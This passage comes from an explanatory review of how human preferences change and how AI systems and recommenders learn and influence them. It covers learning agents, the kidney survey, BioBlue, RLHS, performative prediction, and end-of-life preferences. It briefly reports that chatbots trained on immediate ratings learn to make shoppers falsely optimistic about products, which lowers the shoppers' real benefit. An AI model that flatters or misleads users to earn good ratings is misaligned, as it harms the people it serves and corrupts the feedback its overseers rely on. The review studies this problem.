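All this holds even for a system that predicts the person perfectly. A system could correctly predict that a student will work on 60 percent of evenings in March and 90 percent in June, but still be unable to determine whether the student is lazy in March, panicking in June or sensible throughout. To choose between these explanations, it needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which nobody can derive from observation alone. Evans and colleagues make one when they treat stopping for a doughnut as a bias instead of a sign that the person prefers a longer walk with a doughnut at the end. People constantly make similar assumptions about each other and often agree on them,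 which suggests that a system could learn some of them from us.

### When the person is still learning

A change near the goal can also mean that the person has found out what they like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied how a robot could help someone who is still finding this out. In each round, the person asks for one of several options. The robot sees the request and decides which option the person gets. Only the person then finds out how good that option is.

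A robot that assumes a person knows their own tastes but occasionally makes mistakes will supply whatever they request most often. Chan and colleagues proved that such a robot can settle permanently on the wrong option. Suppose someone tries an unfamiliar coffee once, gets a bad cup and goes back to their usual. The robot then serves the usual every time, so the person never discovers that the new coffee is normally better. If the robot sometimes offers the other options, and the person most often requests whatever has been best on average so far, they will eventually settle on the best one.

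They also found that people who choose badly on their own can be easier to help. For example, a person who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure will abandon good options after a single disappointment, but a robot can tell from each request whether the last round went well. When every round is either a success or a failure, the robot can use this information to do as well as the best possible strategy.

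Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found something similar in simulations. In one, a learner chose between two buttons that each delivered an apple or a banana at random. A person who already knew this would have no reason to prefer either button, so their choices would reveal nothing about which fruit they liked. A learner who got an apple and pressed the same button again probably liked apples.

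They then simulated a learner moving around a small grid, with 25 possible sets of preferences, so a random guess would be right 4 percent of the time. After 181 attempts, a system that wrongly assumed the learner's behaviour was settled gave the true preferences a probability only slightly above 4 percent. A system that knew the learner was learning, but was somewhat wrong about how, usually did much better. Observing someone learn isn't always an advantage, though, because settled behaviour was more informative when people were very decisive.

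The most general results are in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026). They assume that the person has a fixed true reward function, does not discount the future and gets better at choosing over time. They consider two types of learner. A "no-regret" learner may choose badly at first, but their average loss compared with the best choices shrinks towards zero. A "Boltzmann" learner follows the exponential rule using their own estimates of the rewards, which get closer to the true values over time.

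| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible | Bound conjectured |
| How often someone who follows the exponential rule and knows the rewards would choose each option | Impossible in general | Bound conjectured |
| The value of every option | Impossible in general | Possible, with average error shrinking over time |

If someone tries several restaurants and then always goes to the Thai one, an observer can tell that they like it best, but not whether they think the Italian restaurant is nearly as good or terrible. That difference will matter when the Thai restaurant closes. The impossibility proof uses the same idea. A person who always picks the first option loses nothing, whether the other options are worthless or just as good as the first.

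A Boltzmann learner still goes to the other restaurants sometimes. If they eventually choose the Thai one 60 percent of the time, the Italian one 30 percent and a Greek one 10 percent, and their α is 1, then the Thai restaurant is worth ln 2 = 0.69 more than the Italian, which is worth ln 3 = 1.10 more than the Greek. The observer can include the early, uninformed visits, because they matter less as the record grows. But the observer must know α, and the person must have tried every option.

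Abdel Sadek and colleagues get their guarantee for a no-regret learner from a simple strategy of treating the person's latest choice as the best one. This makes sense if later choices are better informed. A system using this strategy would conclude that Read and van Leeuwen's office workers really wanted chocolate, which would be right if they had been learning but wrong if they were giving in to temptation. The guarantees also don't cover someone whose wishes change every time a deadline approaches, because the researchers assume that the true rewards stay the same.

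### What the kidney study measured

All of these results concern simulated or idealised people. Keswani and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how unstable real people's answers are. Their kidney study began with 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks. The main results come from the 404 who completed at least three sessions, so they leave out people who lost interest.

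Participants made 60 choices in each session. The patient descriptions covered eight features, such as the number of children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the extra years of life a transplant would provide. Six cases appeared twice in every session, in a different layout each time so that participants would not recognise them.

Between 6 and 20 percent of answers changed, depending on the case. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when the features were more evenly split, when they took more features into account and, to a smaller extent, when they took longer to answer. We would expect this pattern if people found some decisions hard, even if their values hadn't changed.

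To look for deeper changes, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the predictions of models from different sessions on 10,000 new cases. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions increased (correlation −0.12).

The researchers split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their models. The 147 people who were more stable on both relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have got tired and started taking a shortcut. The 153 people who were less stable on both changed how much weight they gave to different features. The remaining 104 were more stable on only one measure.

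The 16-percentage-point gap in error rates between the least and most stable groups came from models trained separately on each person. With a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was only 5 points, but this model made more errors for every group. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable people also got worse as more time passed after training.

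Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer to a case 80 percent of the time and departs from it at random, even a perfect model of their values will mispredict 20 percent of their answers. Error that rises over time is better evidence that something about the person has changed, but it could still reflect fatigue.

Nobody in the study was approaching a goal, so the study can't show whether preferences change near one. To measure the effect of nearness, researchers would have to ask people the same question at several distances from an outcome they wanted for themselves, such as an operation.

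### Needs that end, learned as needs that don't

A person's distance from a setpoint can mislead a system in another way. The eater described earlier has a setpoint of 10 units of food, and drive is the square of the distance from it. If a system watches the eater consume only the first three units, it sees a total reward of 51, or 17 per unit. If it then assumes that every unit is worth the same, it will expect 20 units to be worth 340. They are actually worth 0, because a person who is 10 units too full is as badly off as one who is 10 units short.

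To avoid this mistake, a system needs data on what people do once they have had enough. It also needs a reward function in which the value of each extra unit can shrink or become negative. Something with a setpoint, such as food, becomes harmful beyond a certain amount, while more money is usually still worth having, even though each extra pound matters less.

Even a system that has the right reward function may not act on it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The researchers described the objectives to the models and reported the rewards after every step, so the models did not have to infer anyone's values. Each model did ten 100-step runs of each task.

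In the simplest setpoint task, the model chose how much to consume at each step, while random changes pushed the level up or down. Each unit consumed earned 1 point. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points per step for every unit of distance. Suppose a model at the target consumed 20 units too many and then stopped. The level would fall by about 1 unit per step on average, so the model would gain 20 points and lose roughly 1,550 before the penalties ended.

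Both models could largely maintain a single setpoint. They failed mainly when they had to balance two objectives. Typically, a model did well for tens of steps, then pushed one quantity up without limit and neglected the other, even when the penalties outweighed the gains. Sometimes the amounts grew at every step. In other runs, the model repeated a pattern that the task didn't call for. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were copying their own earlier actions, which they could see in the record, instead of learning from the consequences.

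The researchers identified these patterns partly by reading the records themselves, and they ran each model only ten times. Both models are also far behind current ones, which may fail at very different rates. But the tasks do show that a correct description of a limited need doesn't guarantee limited behaviour. Developers of an assistant that orders groceries would have to test both whether it has learned how much is enough and whether it still stops there after a hundred orders.

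### Asking again after the consequences

People give most RLHF ratings immediately after a response, before they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a system for making people optimistic. If a chatbot tells a shopper that a television has the resolution they need, the shopper will give the chatbot a good rating, and may find out only at home that the claim was false.

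Their alternative is to show the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. An AI model predicts what the user will buy and whether it will meet their needs. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot can't influence those errors through what it tells the user, so exaggerating doesn't earn it a better rating.

An online study with 200 people compared the two methods. Each participant received a requirement, asked a chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

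| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would not have noticed the difference. On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, which counted as a benefit of 0.

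The participants' preferences did not change in this study. They had a fixed requirement and learned whether a product met it, so hindsight corrected a false belief. Hindsight would help with a home buyer who misjudged the damp, but not necessarily with one who loses interest in gardens. The training ratings also came from a language model standing in for people, which could matter when outcomes are far apart in time. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. A simulated judge might therefore approve of a long wait that a real person would hate.

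Another approach is to wait and ask the same person again. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer, then asks them again when it finds a later email on the same subject. Someone who asked about hotels, for example, might be asked for a second rating when the booking confirmation arrives. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

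Trust ratings changed 40 times, 32 of them downwards. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy on a chatbot's advice, then learned that the employer had repealed the policy. But some people became more positive, including one who checked an answer against several research papers and raised the scores for relevance and accuracy.

The fall in trust is weak evidence of a general pattern. Its p-value was .045, and the researchers tested five kinds of rating. Five independent tests have about a 23 percent chance of producing at least one p-value below .05 by luck. More than two thirds of the conversations the extension recorded were about homework. A matching email also doesn't prove that anyone followed the chatbot's advice. The study does show that repeated ratings are practical to collect, and that raters can often explain what changed their mind.

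### What a system would have to record

To learn values from behaviour near a goal, a system would first need to measure how far away the goal was at each choice. It should record the time left, the work left and the chance of success separately, because each can make people try harder. For the café customers with bonus stamps, it would also need data on how much progress they thought they had made.

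Observing behaviour at two distances from the goal is rarely enough to tell which discounting formula a person follows. The student's evenings fit exponential discounting and also fit hyperbolic discounting with a k of about 0.28 per week. Halfway between the two periods, the exponential formula predicts that the student will work on 72 percent of evenings, and the hyperbolic one predicts 66 percent. Distinguishing the two formulas with reasonable confidence would take roughly 300 evenings at that one distance. No student has that many, so a system would have to combine data from many people and assume that they discount in similar ways.

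The system would also need to know about the person's state, such as how hungry or short of money they were and what they knew. It should observe people with state and distance varying independently. If people always shop for dinner when they are hungry and dinner is near, their choices can't show whether hunger or nearness matters. The record also has to include people who have already got what they wanted, or the system may never learn that they would stop.

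Finally, the system would need to ask people later whether they stand by their choices. Their answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies. Nor do the answers settle which judgement the system should serve, since trusting a later judgement over an earlier one is itself a normative assumption. People who have just eaten may also underestimate how much they will want food tomorrow. It would therefore make sense to ask people more than once, in different states, and to record what they have learned in between.

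A good time to ask the woman would be a year after she moved into the flat, when the repairs on the old house would have been finished. If she then said she wished she had bought the house, it would seem more likely that she had chosen the flat out of impatience with a year of repairs. If she still preferred the flat, impatience would be a less likely explanation, though she might have grown attached to her home by then.

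## Do changing preferences settle down or run away?

A fixed point is a state that a changing system stays in once it gets there. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows. A pendulum is at a stable fixed point when it hangs straight down and at an unstable one when it is balanced upside down, where the slightest push makes it fall.

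### One person between two goals

Suppose a person stands between two attractive goals that are ten steps apart, and each pulls with a strength of 10 minus the number of steps to it. Halfway between them, both pulls are 5 and the person stays put. If the person takes one step towards the first goal, its pull rises to 6 and the other's falls to 4, so the person takes another step the same way and the gap between the pulls widens. The midpoint is an unstable fixed point, because after a step in either direction the person continues to the nearer goal.

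A goal that is both attractive and frightening has the opposite effect. The point where fear and desire balance, two steps away from the goal in the earlier example, is a stable fixed point, though an uncomfortable one.

Hunger and thirst also form a stable balance, because each weakens as a person satisfies it. The balance between two competing goals is unstable only if each goal attracts a person more strongly as they get closer to it.

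If this is how people choose, small events matter most while people are undecided. If the woman had been equally drawn to the house and the flat, one sunny viewing could have decided where she lived for the next ten years. An AI assistant that happened to mention the flat first could have had the same effect. Once she was close to getting either home, changing her mind would have taken much more. The players in the fishing game grew more reluctant to switch as their net filled up, which fits the prediction that people are harder to sway near a goal, but their behavior doesn't test whether small events matter most while people are undecided.

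### When aspirations level off

Suppose a person regards an income of c + 0.6y as enough, where y is their current income and c is a fixed amount, and works until they earn it. If c and their starting income are both 1,000, they first aim for 1,600, then 1,960, 2,176 and 2,306. Each round closes 40 percent of the remaining distance to 2,500, which is 2.5c. At that income, "enough" is 1,000 + 0.6 × 2,500 = 2,500, so they stop.

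With a coefficient of 1, the target rises by another 1,000 every round, so the person never has enough. The same is true with a coefficient of 1.1, where each increase is larger than the last.

Van Praag estimated that a 1 percent rise in income raises aspirations by about 0.6 percent. This relationship is a curve, but a similar rule applies, and aspirations level off if a 1 percent rise in income raises them by less than 1 percent. On his estimate, a person's aspirations should therefore settle, provided that comparing people with different incomes shows how one person responds to a pay rise.

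Other people's incomes can keep a person's aspirations from settling. Stutzer found that aspirations also rise with the average income in a person's community. Suppose two neighbours each regard as enough a fixed amount c, plus 0.6 times their own income, plus 0.5 times the other's income. Either neighbour's target would settle if the other's income stayed fixed. But if both keep reaching their targets, neither target ever settles, because the coefficients add up to 1.1, which is more than 1.

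### When a system learns from the person it influences

A system that learns what someone wants can create a similar loop. Imagine a video app that estimates how much a person likes cooking videos, on a scale where 0 is indifference and negative numbers are dislike. Without the app, the person's score would be b. The app's last estimate, m, determines how many cooking videos it shows, and these change the person's preference to

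preference = b + s × m

where s measures how strongly the estimate affects the preference. Each week, the app measures the new preference exactly and uses it as its next estimate. With b = 10 and a first estimate of 10, the estimates develop as follows.

| s | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | Settles at 20 |
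| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | Runs away |
| −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 | Settles at 6.7 |
| −1.2 | 10 | −2 | 12.4 | −4.9 | 15.9 | Swings more and more widely |

The fixed point is b / (1 − s), and each week multiplies the distance from it by s. The loop therefore settles if s is between −1 and 1, but not at 10. With s = 0.5, it settles at 20, so the app has doubled the preference that it now estimates perfectly.

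Nobody's liking for cooking videos can grow forever. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) criticises an earlier model of recommendation for predicting unlimited interest in one kind of content. In practice, a preference that "runs away" keeps changing until something else stops it, such as the number of hours in a day.

A positive s might describe an appetite that grows with exposure, and a negative s satiation. This is an inference, since the psychological experiments did not measure s, but there is evidence for both effects. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, each extra exposure to a product's shape raised people's rating of it by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. The same person could easily tire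 of a song within an evening and grow fonder of it over a month.

The sign of s might also change when a person reaches a goal. Seeing more flats could have made the woman keener on flats while she was looking for a home, but more listings would only have annoyed her once she had moved in. The loop could therefore amplify her interest before the purchase and dampen it afterwards, although we know of no experiment that has tested this.

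People can also resist a platform's influence by reading less of what it recommends. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their latest opinion and what the platform recommends. Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the user starts out firmly against a policy (−1), and the platform keeps recommending articles in favour of it (+1). A user who reads everything ends up at 0.25, mildly in favour. One who gradually stops reading returns to −1, and one who cuts back only after drifting too far can stay within a limit they have chosen. The model assumes that people drift back to their original opinion when they stop reading, so it isn't evidence that they do.

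### The general condition for retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, found a condition that covers much more than one person and one number. A performative prediction is one that changes what it predicts. If a bank judges a borrower to be risky and charges a higher interest rate, for example, the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues asked what happens when developers respond by retraining the model on the new data, again and again. Their answer depends on three quantities:

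- Sensitivity (ε) is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The researchers measure the shift by how far one would have to move the data points, on average, to turn the old data into the new.
- Strong convexity (γ) concerns the loss, which is the penalty for a model's errors. It is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If γ is high, even a slightly wrong model has a clearly higher loss, so the data pin down the best model firmly.
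- Smoothness (β) is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the model or a data point moves by one unit. If β is high, a small shift in the data can move the best model a long way.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β, because each round multiplies the distance between any two possible models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, all starting points lead to the same place. In the video example with squared errors, γ and β are both 2 and the sensitivity ε is the absolute value of s, so the condition holds when s is between −1 and 1, as in the table.

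If any part of the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a fitness app predicts each day how likely its user is to go for a run. If the predicted probability is at least 50 percent, the app congratulates the user in advance, and the user feels virtuous and stays home. Otherwise it sends a reminder, and the user runs. If the app retrains on only the latest day, its predicted probability will alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues use the same pattern to show that a stable point need not exist.

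The condition is sufficient for stability, but later work found others. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) showed that retraining can converge without a convex loss, which large neural networks don't have, if the data respond to the model in a somewhat different way than the original theorem assumes. Even for simpler models, the original theorem doesn't automatically apply to choices between two options. Developers usually train these models with log loss, which is not strongly convex unless they add a penalty for extreme parameters.

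According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), finding a single stable model above the threshold can be computationally infeasible even when one exists. But if developers use a standard learning method and then pick at random among the models it produced along the way, the resulting mixture is close to stable however people respond. A mixture is stable if no single model would have predicted better, on average, on the data that the mixture generates.

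One such method is to retrain on all past data. The fitness app's predictions would then be 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on, approaching 0.5. But the user still runs every other day because of the app's messages, so a developer who looked only at the model would wrongly think everything had settled.

### Slow updates and slow people

Retraining on all past data works partly because it makes the system respond more slowly. Slower updates can stop swings that grow through overreaction, but they only slow down a preference that keeps moving in the same direction. Suppose the video app moves its estimate only halfway towards the latest preference each week. With s = −1.2, the estimates go 10, 4, 4.6, 4.54, settling down instead of swinging more and more widely. With s = 1.2, they go 10, 16, 22.6, 29.9 and keep growing.

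Using old data, however, can make the estimate unstable. With stronger satiation, say s = −2.4, moving halfway each week still leads to a stable estimate if the app uses this week's preference. If it uses last week's, it keeps correcting for a preference that has since changed, and the swings grow by about 10 percent a week. People overcorrect in the same way in an unfamiliar shower when the water takes a while to respond to the tap.

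A person's own expectations can lag too. Curmei and colleagues simulated a user who likes content more when it is better than expected, and whose expectations are an average of past experience. At first, good recommendations pleasantly surprise the user, whose interest grows. Expectations then catch up, a slightly dull video disappoints, and interest falls while expectations remain high. The user then stays bored until expectations drop far enough for something to surprise them again. When the researchers added a pull towards a baseline taste, the swings continued but stayed closer to that taste. They did not compare these simulations with a real platform, and they knew of no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature.

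People may also respond to a system gradually. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) extended the theory to populations that take time to react, including groups that react at different speeds. They found conditions under which both ordinary retraining and a lazier version converge.

When tastes respond gradually, it is hard to tell early on where a loop will lead. Suppose that each week the person's taste moves a tenth of the way towards the level the app's current estimate would eventually produce. After two weeks, their taste has risen from 10 to 11.0 if s = 0.5, and to 12.4 if s = 1.2. A noisy experiment might not distinguish these two cases. After a year, their taste is about 19 in the first case and 118 in the second.

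### What happens on real platforms

Most experiments on online platforms last two weeks or less, so they may miss slower changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The experts agreed that long-run effects seldom have the opposite sign from short-run ones, though effects often change in size. On social media, a change in how the platform ranks content can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users.

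We would expect growth to slow down in a loop with s between 0 and 1. The evidence is indirect because platforms measure how much people use them, and people can use an app more without liking it more. Treated and untreated users may also share one recommendation model, so an experiment would capture only part of the loop.

In the exceptions, the early effect later reversed. When Facebook stopped using several measures of quality, including one that detects clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, people watched 0.5 percent less after three weeks, but more than a comparison group after three months. A system that learned from the first few weeks would have moved in the wrong direction both times.

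A randomised experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform shows how the recommender itself can prolong the effects of a disturbance. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform slightly boosted these videos in the feeds of a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user after one of the videos appeared.

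Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 others and found that the treated users spent 14.75 percent more time on the app at night during the campaign. Over the next eight weeks, the difference ranged from about 3.6 to 6.9 percent and was lowest in the last week. Games also took up about 4 percent more of treated users' recommendation feeds than of other users', both during the campaign and in the eight weeks after it.

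The researchers think the platform had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it lacked the data to correct the mistake until the campaign supplied it. Night use fell back slowly, as it would near a stable fixed point, but the feed seems to have moved to a new state and stayed there for at least two months.

On X (formerly Twitter), some effects persisted because users changed their own surroundings. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American users to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small effect. Switching the other way had no comparable effect in the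 opposite direction.

The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. In a system with this kind of memory, removing a disturbance doesn't restore the old state. But Gauthier and colleagues did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who had it switched off had already been using it before the study, some perhaps for years, and may have differed from the other participants in other ways.

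Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

Short exposure to slanted recommendations may not even change opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of them, some participants got mostly recommendations that shared the slant of the video they had just watched, and others got an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their political attitudes. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so the study rules out a large immediate effect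 but gives little evidence about how small effects might add up over years.

Studying one user at a time can also miss changes in a group. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed makes political debate less segregated, because people spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. Surveys of individual attitudes would not show this. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated an online shop using Amazon data and found that repeatedly retraining the recommender made each customer's purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on fewer products. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) adds that creators respond to recommendations too. If cooking videos do well, people will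 make more of them, which is another way a taste can reinforce itself.

### A stable state can be a bad one

Stability makes a system easier to predict, and a developer who sees retraining converge may take it as a sign of success. This is partly justified, because Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the data are not very sensitive to the model, every stable point is close to the model with the lowest possible loss.

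With higher sensitivity, the two can be far apart. Suppose an app offers a learner a number of piano lessons each month, and the learner wants 0.8 lessons for every one offered. The app's score is the number wanted times the number offered, minus half the square of the number offered. The app starts by offering 10 lessons, and the learner wants 8. The app treats that 8 as fixed and calculates that offering 8 would give the highest score. The learner then wants 6.4, so the app offers 6.4, and the number keeps shrinking toward zero. The score falls from 30 toward 0, the lowest possible score in this example.

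The process is stable because the sensitivity of 0.8 is below the threshold of 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that such cases exist and gives an example in which this happens whenever the sensitivity is between half the threshold and the threshold. An app that anticipated its own effect on the learner could avoid the trap, but it would then have a reason to change what people want, which has its own dangers.

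The piano app fails by its own measure, but a system can also succeed by its own measure and still settle in a state that the person would reject. Someone may gamble every evening for years while wishing they didn't. This can happen to groups too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender that settles into a locally stable state biased against one group of users, even though there was no such bias at the start for the feedback loop to amplify.

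For these reasons, *Constructive Alignment* requires more than stable preferences. It proposes treating alignment as the control of how preferences develop, and says this development should be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. It also distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A person's wants could then change from hour to hour without cause for concern, as long as the changes did not weaken their longer-lasting goals, identity or values.

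There is also a case for letting preferences drift, because a system that resists every disturbance will keep its mistakes. In Chan and colleagues' study, the robot that always served the usual coffee was stable, but it prevented the person from finding a better one. Luo and colleagues make the same argument about the sleep campaign, which they say helped the platform escape a poor equilibrium and match videos to people better. But the campaign was meant to get people to bed, and it kept them up. We can't tell from watch time whether it corrected an error, because that depends on what those viewers thought about it the next morning.

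The same question applies to an AI system's aims. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* argues that advanced systems may well have aims that change fundamentally during their lifetime. Researchers would then need to guide those aims to an equilibrium that fits human values, instead of choosing the right aims in advance. But if human values also change, an equilibrium that fits them today may not fit them later.

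### Are human values stable at all?

Contributors to online forums about AI alignment disagree about whether people have stable values. One view is that people's values are fairly stable, even though they have many goals. Someone who loses their religion, for example, usually still wants to help others and changes only their beliefs about how. But this stability has only had to last for a human lifetime. It may also depend on constant reinforcement, such as the pleasure of seeing someone else happy, and we don't know whether it would survive without that.

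A more sceptical view is that "values" are labels we attach afterwards to patterns in what people do. On this view, people behave as they do because of their circumstances, so when their circumstances change, the pattern changes too, but no underlying values have drifted. Worrying about value drift would then mostly reflect attachment to the values one happens to have now.

Critics reply that every value has a cause, including the ones we most want to keep, so having a cause can't be a reason to give a value up. Someone who opposes cruelty because of their upbringing still has no reason to become indifferent to it. The sceptic can answer that the argument is only a description of how minds work, not a recommendation to give up any values, but then it also gives us no reason to stop protecting our values.

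Others think the two sides are talking about different things. They define a person's values as what that person would want after learning more and thinking carefully. Under this definition, a change caused by a brain injury is drift, but a change caused by a good argument is not, because it brings the person closer to their values. Values defined this way are more stable but much harder to observe, and neither the seven-week study on X nor the two-week study that asked about kidneys measured them.

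Whether the woman's values changed depends on how we define them. If they are her ranking of homes, they changed three weeks before she signed. If they are what she would want on reflection, they may have stayed the same for eight years, in which case she misjudged them either when she planned for the house or when she bought the flat.

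## Which of a person's earlier and later preferences should count?

Suppose the woman who saved for a house had expected to waver. Five years before the purchase, she moved her savings into an account that pays out only if she and a friend both sign. She made the friend promise not to sign if she lost her nerve and wanted a flat instead. Three weeks before the purchase, she asks for the money to buy a flat. She is sober and well rested, and she has read the surveyor's report. The friend must either break the promise or refuse what she wants now.

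Medicine has some of the best evidence on whether people still want what they chose earlier, because patients often make decisions about a situation years before they are in it.

### Plans for birth and death

In a 1984 study, the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked 18 women about pain and anaesthesia before, during and after labour. A month before the birth and in early labour, they tended to want to avoid anaesthesia. Their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain during active labour, but had shifted back a month after the birth.

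The return suggests that the women's values had not changed for good, but it does not show which preference a midwife should follow. The women wanted to avoid anaesthesia for all but a few hours, but they could feel the pain they were deciding about only during those hours. A month later, they may again have found the pain hard to imagine, just as people who have eaten find hunger hard to imagine. The study included 18 women, so it shows that such a swing can happen, but not how common it is.

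Research on dying patients shows what happens to people's plans when the time comes to carry them out and they have new symptoms, new fears and better information. All of these can also arise near a goal. But dying patients are not usually approaching a goal, so the research can't show whether people try harder or lose their nerve when success is near.

The most recent review of this research, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), covers 25 studies with 5,711 patients. Researchers asked the patients at least twice about their goals (such as living longer or being comfortable), particular treatments, or where they wanted to die. In ten studies, at least half of the patients changed their answer at least once. Changes were often associated with patients' health, mood or understanding of their prognosis. In one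 study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment.

Counting everyone who ever changes an answer can exaggerate how unstable people are. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed was 7 percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. Some of that increase could come from answering errors. Suppose a patient has a settled view but, through tiredness or misunderstanding, gives the opposite answer one time in ten. The patient has an 18 percent chance of seeming to change if asked twice, and a 52 percent chance if asked seven times. However, a few studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which hides change.

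*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, an older review by Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), found that more than 70 percent of preferences were stable in 17 of its 24 studies. This seems to contradict the newer review, but the two cover different periods and use different thresholds. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019) asked 104 patients each month whether they cared more about prolonging life or about comfort, and 68 percent never changed their answer. That result falls just short of the older review's 70 percent threshold for stability, yet it is far too stable to meet the newer review's 50 percent threshold. The figure may also overstate stability, because the researchers followed 30 of the patients for only a month.

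The 33 cancer patients who changed their preferences moved in no consistent direction. Temptation or severe pain should push most people the same way, as temptation seemed to in the snack study. These patients seem more likely to have been responding to their individual circumstances, or to have found the options nearly equal.

People may change their goals more often near the end of life. *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer* followed 29 people. Of those in the late phase of their illness, 86 percent changed their goals, compared with 27 percent in the early phase. The changes seemed to follow new symptoms, the course of the disease and events such as the death of a close relative. The study was small and was designed to generate hypotheses, not test them.

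Patients' deeper aims may be no more stable than their wishes about particular treatments. Murali and colleagues found that goals changed about as often as treatment preferences did, but this question has had little testing. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and found that most measured wishes about specific treatments and few examined what mattered most to people.

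Writing an advance care plan doesn't reliably make a person's preferences stable. Auriemma and colleagues found more stable preferences among people who had taken part in advance care planning, but those people may have been surer of their wishes to begin with. In the newer review, planning between interviews made no clear difference to stability. Murali and colleagues conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of producing instructions for doctors to follow.

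### Can an earlier self bind a later one?

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders them to ignore his pleas for release. Philosophers call this precommitment. It makes sense when a person foresees a failure of judgment and arranges help beforehand. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes someone who makes a friend promise never to hand over a cigarette, even if begged. The friend can refuse because addiction clouds judgment, and Parfit thinks extreme pain or stress might do the same. When nothing clouds a person's judgment, he says, most of us believe that the person can always release others from promises they made to him or her.

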